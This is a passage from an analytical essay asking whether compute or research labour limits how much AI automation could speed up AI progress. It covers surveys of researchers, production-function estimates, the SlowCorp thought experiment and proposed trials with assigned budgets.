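Universities have even fewer chips, and one of their best-known successes was also a reconstruction. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far better than earlier methods, but it didn't immediately publish the details. A small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design built RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

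Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. The RoseTTAFold team used 64 V100 chips for four weeks. The estimate seems to assume that the chips ran without their specialised matrix units, which are about four times as fast. If the team did use them, the total could have been nearly twice AlphaFold 2's. Either way, the team needed only a modest cluster, and it already knew that the problem could be solved, which was a great advantage.

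Academics have also had original ideas that the large labs adopted, such as FlashAttention. Methods like it suit researchers with few chips because a short test can show whether they work.

We can't infer much about the effect of compute from how few leading methods now come from universities. Researchers often leave for companies, which offer far more compute and much higher pay, so universities lose labour as their share of chips shrinks.

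### When AI began to write the code

Labour has grown suddenly in the leading labs. At Google DeepMind, which has published the most detail, AI systems write over 75% of production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September.

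Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases. The systems help to design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

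Both accounts could be true if AI is doing much of the work needed to keep progress on its usual trend as ideas become harder to find. Frequent releases also needn't mean that capabilities grew faster. The four Gemini 4 models that Google released in the five weeks from 13 October offer different trade-offs between speed and depth. Each account also fits the incentives of its setting. A safety assessment that found a large acceleration would call for stronger precautions, while a newspaper interview is a chance to impress investors and customers.

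#### How much acceleration should we expect?

Even a large increase in labour would be hard to see in a few months of data. The table shows the production function's predictions for a lab that gains labour while its experiment compute stays fixed, with a weight of two thirds on compute. The last column converts faster algorithmic progress into a faster rise in capabilities, assuming that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and that efficiency was growing threefold a year before the lab gained labour.

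| Effective labour | Algorithmic progress, σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | Rise in capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 7–8% faster |
| × 4 | 1.47 | 1.59 | 1.71 | 19–29% faster |
| × 10 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 2.66 | 30–67% faster |

The fourfold row matches the productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported for themselves, which is probably too high. Even so, a lab that gained that much labour in April would have been only one to one and a half months ahead of its old trend by September. A lead that small could easily fail to show up in a capability index. Google's finding is therefore evidence against a very large effect of AI labour so far, but it provides almost no evidence about σ.

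#### Why progress may not have sped up

The sceptics' explanation is that compute is scarce, so AI systems write code for more experiments than the lab has chips to run. AI labour also uses chips, and at OpenAI it uses a fast-growing share of research compute. Stewart describes the company's spending on AI coding as soaring. When AI systems run on chips that would otherwise train test models, a lab gives up some experiments to gain labour. Google attributes Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, which also fits this view.

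AI may instead have helped only with coding, which is one part of a researcher's job alongside choosing questions, designing tests and interpreting results. If coding used to take 40% of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, they would get 1.67 times as much done (the first row of the table). In that case, the total supply of research labour would have grown far less than the share of AI-written code suggests. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, records a similar disagreement among observers. Some see the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

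People may also be too slow to direct and check the work. About 88% of Google's code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions, and an engineer who has to correct an AI system several times saves some typing but little attention. If human labour is the limit, a more reliable AI system could speed up research without extra chips, whereas the same improvement would achieve much less if compute is the limit. A flat trend in 2026 is equally consistent with both explanations.

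Finally, it may be too early to tell. AI's share of Google's code was still 44% in April, and Argon came out in October. A large training run takes months, and developers have to settle most of its recipe beforehand, so much of the research behind Argon probably predates the change. Models released in 2027 will be a better test. IFP, a think tank, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but says it is much less well understood how far automation will speed up progress in capabilities.

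If AI labour had already given the closed labs a large advantage, the labs with less compute should have fallen further behind in 2026. Epoch AI expected in April that this would happen within a few years, because companies with more chips can run more AI researchers. Raschka's figures don't show it yet. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and its successor K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But a benefit that both groups share would leave the gap unchanged, and Chinese labs use AI to write code too. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would first use its next model to make its own staff more productive.

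## What researchers say about the limit, and the trials that could test it

AI researchers have seen projects delayed by shortages of chips and of staff, and several surveys have asked them whether compute or staff matters more. Most say both matter. Their answers are fairly good evidence about the effects of small changes in compute or staff, but much weaker evidence about the thousandfold changes at issue in the dispute over an intelligence explosion.

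### How much would less compute slow research?

In the largest survey, more researchers said they would spend extra money on staff than on compute. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed AI researchers in the United States in 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, although 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

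The survey took place before ChatGPT came out, and two thirds of those who finished it worked at universities. Few respondents can have run a near-frontier experiment. CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind the survey, reports that heavy users of compute worried more about getting enough of it and more often made it their first priority. Researchers at leading labs are the heaviest users, so the survey's overall result probably understates how much these researchers value compute.

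Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, tried to estimate that value. Their forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In informal polls, they asked people how much faster their "overall research progress" would be with ten times as much compute, and how much slower with a tenth. On Twitter, 185 people answered the first question, and the median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers answered both questions on Slack. Their median answers were 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth.

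Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that frontier research depends more on compute than the work of these respondents, so they lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. They call this speculation. If progress is proportional to compute raised to some power, a tenfold cut that leaves 40% of the pace implies an exponent of

−log₁₀(0.4) ≈ 0.40.

Others have drawn an exponent of 0.43 from a later step in the forecast. There, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine researchers who work 30 times faster on the same chips, and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. They estimate that each hour would yield 22% as much progress, making research about 7 times faster overall, which gives an exponent of 1 − ln(7)/ln(30) ≈ 0.43. But their formula for the 22%, which extends the 40% figure from a tenfold cut in compute to a thirtyfold one, gives 26%. With that correction, the exponent is 0.40 again.

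Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in an online reply to the Chicago team's guest article for Epoch AI, which argued that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute. Greenblatt disputed that argument but agreed that less compute would slow research substantially. With the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute, Greenblatt expected algorithmic progress to be about half as fast. The table shows the effect of a fivefold cut in compute under each exponent.

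| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Slowdown from a fivefold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Slack median, unadjusted | 0.22 | 1.4-fold |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted figure | 0.40 | 1.9-fold |
| Their sevenfold speed-up | 0.43 | 2.0-fold |
| Greenblatt's assumption | 0.50 | 2.2-fold |
| Compute's share of lab spending | 0.67 | 2.9-fold |

If AI systems did all the research, Greenblatt expected the same fivefold cut to slow progress about 3.5-fold, because the lab would lose AI researchers as well as experiments. Greenblatt gave the lost researchers an exponent of 0.25, which brings the total exponent to 0.75. Five to the power of 0.75 is about 3.3, which Greenblatt rounded up to 3.5.

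These researchers give compute less weight than the labs' budgets imply. That would strengthen the case for an explosion, but not enough. If compute has an exponent of 0.43, labour alone would get 57% of the return of 0.96 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI. That is about 0.55, which is still well below the threshold of 1.

Using a single exponent also assumes that σ is 1, which rules out any ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. But if a fivefold cut in compute halves the pace of research, that result would fit equally well with a σ of 0.71 and a weight of 0.35 on compute. In that case, unlimited labour could speed up research at most 13-fold.

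The Slack answers give a hint about σ because the same people considered both more and less compute. Their median gain from ten times the compute implies an exponent of only 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the median loss from having less. Returns that shrink this quickly suggest a σ below 1. Fitting the production function to both medians gives a σ of about 0.63, a compute weight of 0.12 and a ceiling of 38. But if the median gain had been 1.3 instead of 1.18, σ would be 0.74 and the ceiling about 200. Six people's answers are too few to determine which is closer.

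### Better colleagues, or many more of them

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland also surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, it was 3.25 times.

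This is the source of the sixfold gain that Tom Davidson cites against a tight limit. That gain isn't measured against a real lab, which already employs some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland take the square root and expect a 2.5-fold gain over present staff. Even that is hard to reconcile with a low σ if having better researchers is equivalent to having more of them. With a σ of 0.71 and a weight of two thirds on compute, no amount of labour could speed up research more than 2.8-fold. Either these eight people don't believe in such a ceiling, or they think better judgement gets more out of each experiment in a way that extra staff can't.

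Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

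Most of the five expected the time experiments take to be the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Yet they thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. They expected fewer subtle mistakes, quicker analysis and far more small experiments, which take longer to code than to run. One thought fine-tuning, or adapting a finished model to a task, was limited more by talent than by compute. They disagreed about how much better experiments could be designed. One thought people already choose well and noisy results limit further improvement, while another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and better planning would find more of them.

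People can therefore call compute the main bottleneck and still expect a great deal from extra labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland average the five answers, get about 5, and double it to find the gain in software alone, since roughly half of current progress comes from larger training runs. A tenfold gain from 900 times the labour fits a σ of 0.83 with equal weights, which would cap the gain from adding labour at 32-fold. It also fits a σ of 1 with a weight of two thirds on compute, which implies no cap.

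The answers also depend on how the interviewer asks. When the five estimated the gain from each source separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the product of their estimates averaged about 14, almost three times their direct answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same trouble when they multiplied their own guesses for the separate effects of superhuman AI researchers. They got a 417-fold speed-up, which they thought was too high, and settled on 25.

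Nobody in these surveys has worked in a lab with hundreds of times the usual labour, so they are extrapolating from smaller changes, such as a team growing from five people to ten or a project losing half its chips. Forethought also found its interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

In a more recent survey, published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers about AI tools. The median respondent reported that the tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and about 3 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Waiting for experiments may explain some of the difference between eight times the code and at most twice the value, but some must come from code that was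 of little use.

### Why researchers always want more chips

A researcher's request for chips is evidence only that a few more would be useful, and it may overstate how useful, because labs usually ration chips internally instead of charging for them, and people want more of something when they don't have to pay for it. Giving one researcher ten times the compute also leaves less for everyone else unless the company buys more. The researchers who would spend a doubled budget on staff give equally good evidence that another colleague would be useful.

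In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to AI 2027, Nathan Lambert makes a broader case that progress will be slow. Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, argues that machine learning research depends on looking through data, building intuition and sometimes launching a large run on a hunch. AI systems are good at improving a clear score, but many useful discoveries don't begin that way. While developing Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning, which Lambert calls a lucky find.

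Lambert adds that products have become more complicated. ChatGPT now relies on search, code execution and memory as well as a model, so improving any one part improves the whole product less. Because compute is scarce at all the top labs, Lambert also doubts that they would give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI researchers instead of spending it on fairly reliable gains for the next model.

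Only the last of these points is about compute. The others, about what AI labour can do and how hard the remaining problems are, would slow progress even in a lab with unlimited chips. Lambert suggested watching for a fall in the share of compute used for research rather than for serving customers. OpenAI's share did fall in 2025, but fast-growing sales would cause the same fall even if the company's research were still very productive.

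### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) try to make large changes easier to judge by considering the reverse changes. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
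| Ability | Median at a leading lab | A leading lab after rapid hiring | World's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The working times represent differences in thinking speed. AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, and SlowCorp one whose staff think 50 times slower than NormalCorp's. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. If having fewer, slower researchers would slow progress that much, they argue, having more, faster ones should speed it up by a similar amount. They expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times as fast.

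Inferring AutomatedCorp's gain from SlowCorp's loss is open to the same objection as the slower OpenAI that Davidson's critic imagined, because slower thinking can hurt more than faster thinking helps. With equal weights and a 50-fold change in thinking speed alone, the slow company loses a factor of 7 and the fast one gains the same if σ is 1, but at σ = 0.71 the slow company loses a factor of 14 while the fast one gains only 3.5. Someone who thinks σ is low can therefore agree that SlowCorp would do terribly and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

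Greenblatt and Lifland answer that this would require today's labs to happen to be right at the point where extra labour stops helping. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have about as much compute. A lab like NormalCorp would look to the aliens as an automated lab looks to us, and they might expect little from it for the same reason. The only obvious reason to think our position is different is Davidson's point that today's labs bid for both chips and researchers.

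A different objection, from a reader, is that SlowCorp looks helpless partly because it has had no time to adapt. It has 625,000 H100s per employee, and no one knows how to use that many because today's methods were developed in labs with far fewer. If researchers had always been slow and chips plentiful, labs would have automated the search for good settings and learned to finish large runs in a day. AutomatedCorp would have 50 years of working time to adapt to its own shortage, so the two cases aren't symmetrical, and the damage to SlowCorp probably exaggerates how much labour matters.

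Others replied that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown as fast as raw compute. One participant guessed that labs validate new methods using compute within two orders of magnitude of the final run. Another replied that, taken strictly, this would make most past discoveries useless for the next generation of models, yet labs still use the Transformer. AutomatedCorp could also train smaller models, with about 10^25 FLOP, and run many experiments close to that size. It would give up perhaps three orders of magnitude in training compute, which this participant equated with a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the loss would be more than six years. The smaller size is worthwhile only if it makes research many times faster.

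The exercise can expose inconsistent intuitions, but it contains no data, so a reader who starts with a firm view about σ can keep it.

### Trials with assigned budgets

Ho and Whitfill proposed in 2025 giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well. They describe this as expensive and suggest two cheaper versions. One uses AI systems in place of human staff. In the other, managers only estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

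The table shows what the production function predicts for these cases, with a weight of two thirds on compute and the current pace set to 1.

| Change | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| Twice the compute | 1.55 | 1.59 | 1.62 |
| Twice both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 times the labour | 2.3 | 4.6 | 10.9 |

Asking managers would cost almost nothing, but no manager can tell a gain of 23% from one of 28%. Their answers would still show how much weight to give compute, which affects the ceiling. They could reveal a strong limit only if it were already binding, in which case managers should say that doubling the number of researchers would add nothing. Asking about halving each input as well as doubling it would at least show whether returns shrink as quickly as in the Slack poll.

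A trial with human teams would be more convincing. A lab could randomly assign 20 teams of five to work for six months, half with their normal compute and half with a tenth of it. At $350,000 per person per year, the staff would cost $17.5 million. If compute normally costs twice as much as staff, the compute for both groups would cost about $19 million. The lab would also miss any discoveries the second group would have made with normal compute. If the limit is strong, the teams with little compute would find almost nothing, however well they planned, but if it is weak, they would find smaller experiments that work nearly as well. Because a few discoveries account for most progress, one lucky team could decide the result, so 20 teams may be too few.

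Using AI agents as researchers makes it affordable to test larger differences in labour and compute. A laboratory or university could set agents to improve the training of a small model, in teams of 1, 10 and 100, with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100-hours per team. Running all nine combinations once would take 33,300 chip-hours, or $50,000 to $100,000 at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Ten rounds would cost up to $1 million, plus the cost of running the agents.

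The important result would be how the benefit of extra agents changes with the compute budget. If σ is below 1, a hundred agents should beat one agent by a wide margin when compute is plentiful and by very little when it is scarce. If σ is 1, they should beat it by the same factor at every budget. If σ is above 1, their advantage should be greatest when compute is scarce. This comparison doesn't require knowing the weights in advance.

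Such a trial would measure σ only for small models, and for agents that may duplicate one another's work more than people do. Researchers would have to test the discoveries on larger models to learn whether they matter at the frontier. Ho and Whitfill also propose such tests, but warn that only a few organisations could afford them at full scale. At 2024 prices, a run with 1% of GPT-4.5's compute cost about $3.9 million.

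### Records that labs already have

Other evidence would need no new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish the training compute of new models and yearly spending on human researchers, experiment compute, and compute for running AI systems that do research. They have found no data on the share of spending that goes to running these AI systems. Labs would have to report it separately because it pays for research labour. If a lab counted it as experiment compute, the share of spending recorded as experiment compute would rise even while labour was replacing experiments.

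The most informative years would be those in which a lab's largest training run stopped growing. If experiment compute per researcher kept growing in those years, that would support raw compute as the right measure, which implies a weak limit. If it stopped growing too, that would support the number of near-frontier experiments as the right measure, which implies a strong limit. A series going back to about 2015 would also replace with data the guess that the ratio of experiments to final runs never changed. Compiling it would take a few accountants some weeks. The main drawback for a lab is that competitors could infer its plans, though it could reduce this risk by publishing growth rates or waiting a few years.

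Researchers could test the question of scale more directly with logs of individual experiments. For every change it adopted in a released model, a lab could record the smallest run that showed a benefit, the size of run the team needed to be convinced, the number of failed attempts and the gain in the final model. The Olmo 3 and Moshi teams have accounted for their experiments in this much detail, or nearly so. If the run needed to convince a team stayed at around 1% of the largest run as models grew, the supply of near-frontier experiments would be a real limit. If it shrank to 0.01%, or if small runs ranked ideas in the same order as large ones, a lab with many more researchers could make much more progress on the same chips.

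These logs would have one serious gap. They would miss ideas that work only at scale, because labs rarely test an idea on a large model after it has failed on a small one. To check for such ideas, a lab could choose 20 rejected ideas at random and test them at larger scale. In 2024, all 20 tests would have cost about $8 million if each used 0.1% of GPT-4.5's compute, or about $80 million if each used 1%. If several of the ideas turned out to be valuable, labs would be discarding important discoveries because of small experiments, and no number of extra researchers could recover them without more compute. If all 20 failed again, labs could trust their small experiments more, although 20 failures would still be consistent with one in ten rejected ideas being good.

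Ho and Whitfill also suggest checking whether discoveries come mainly from the labs with the most compute or from the same researchers wherever they work. Anyone who can pay a research assistant could start with published papers and employment histories. If researchers who moved to a lab with fewer chips stopped making discoveries, that would favour a strong limit, and if they kept making them, a weak one. The test would be imperfect because researchers choose when to move, and often leave for a company that has promised them compute for an idea they already have.
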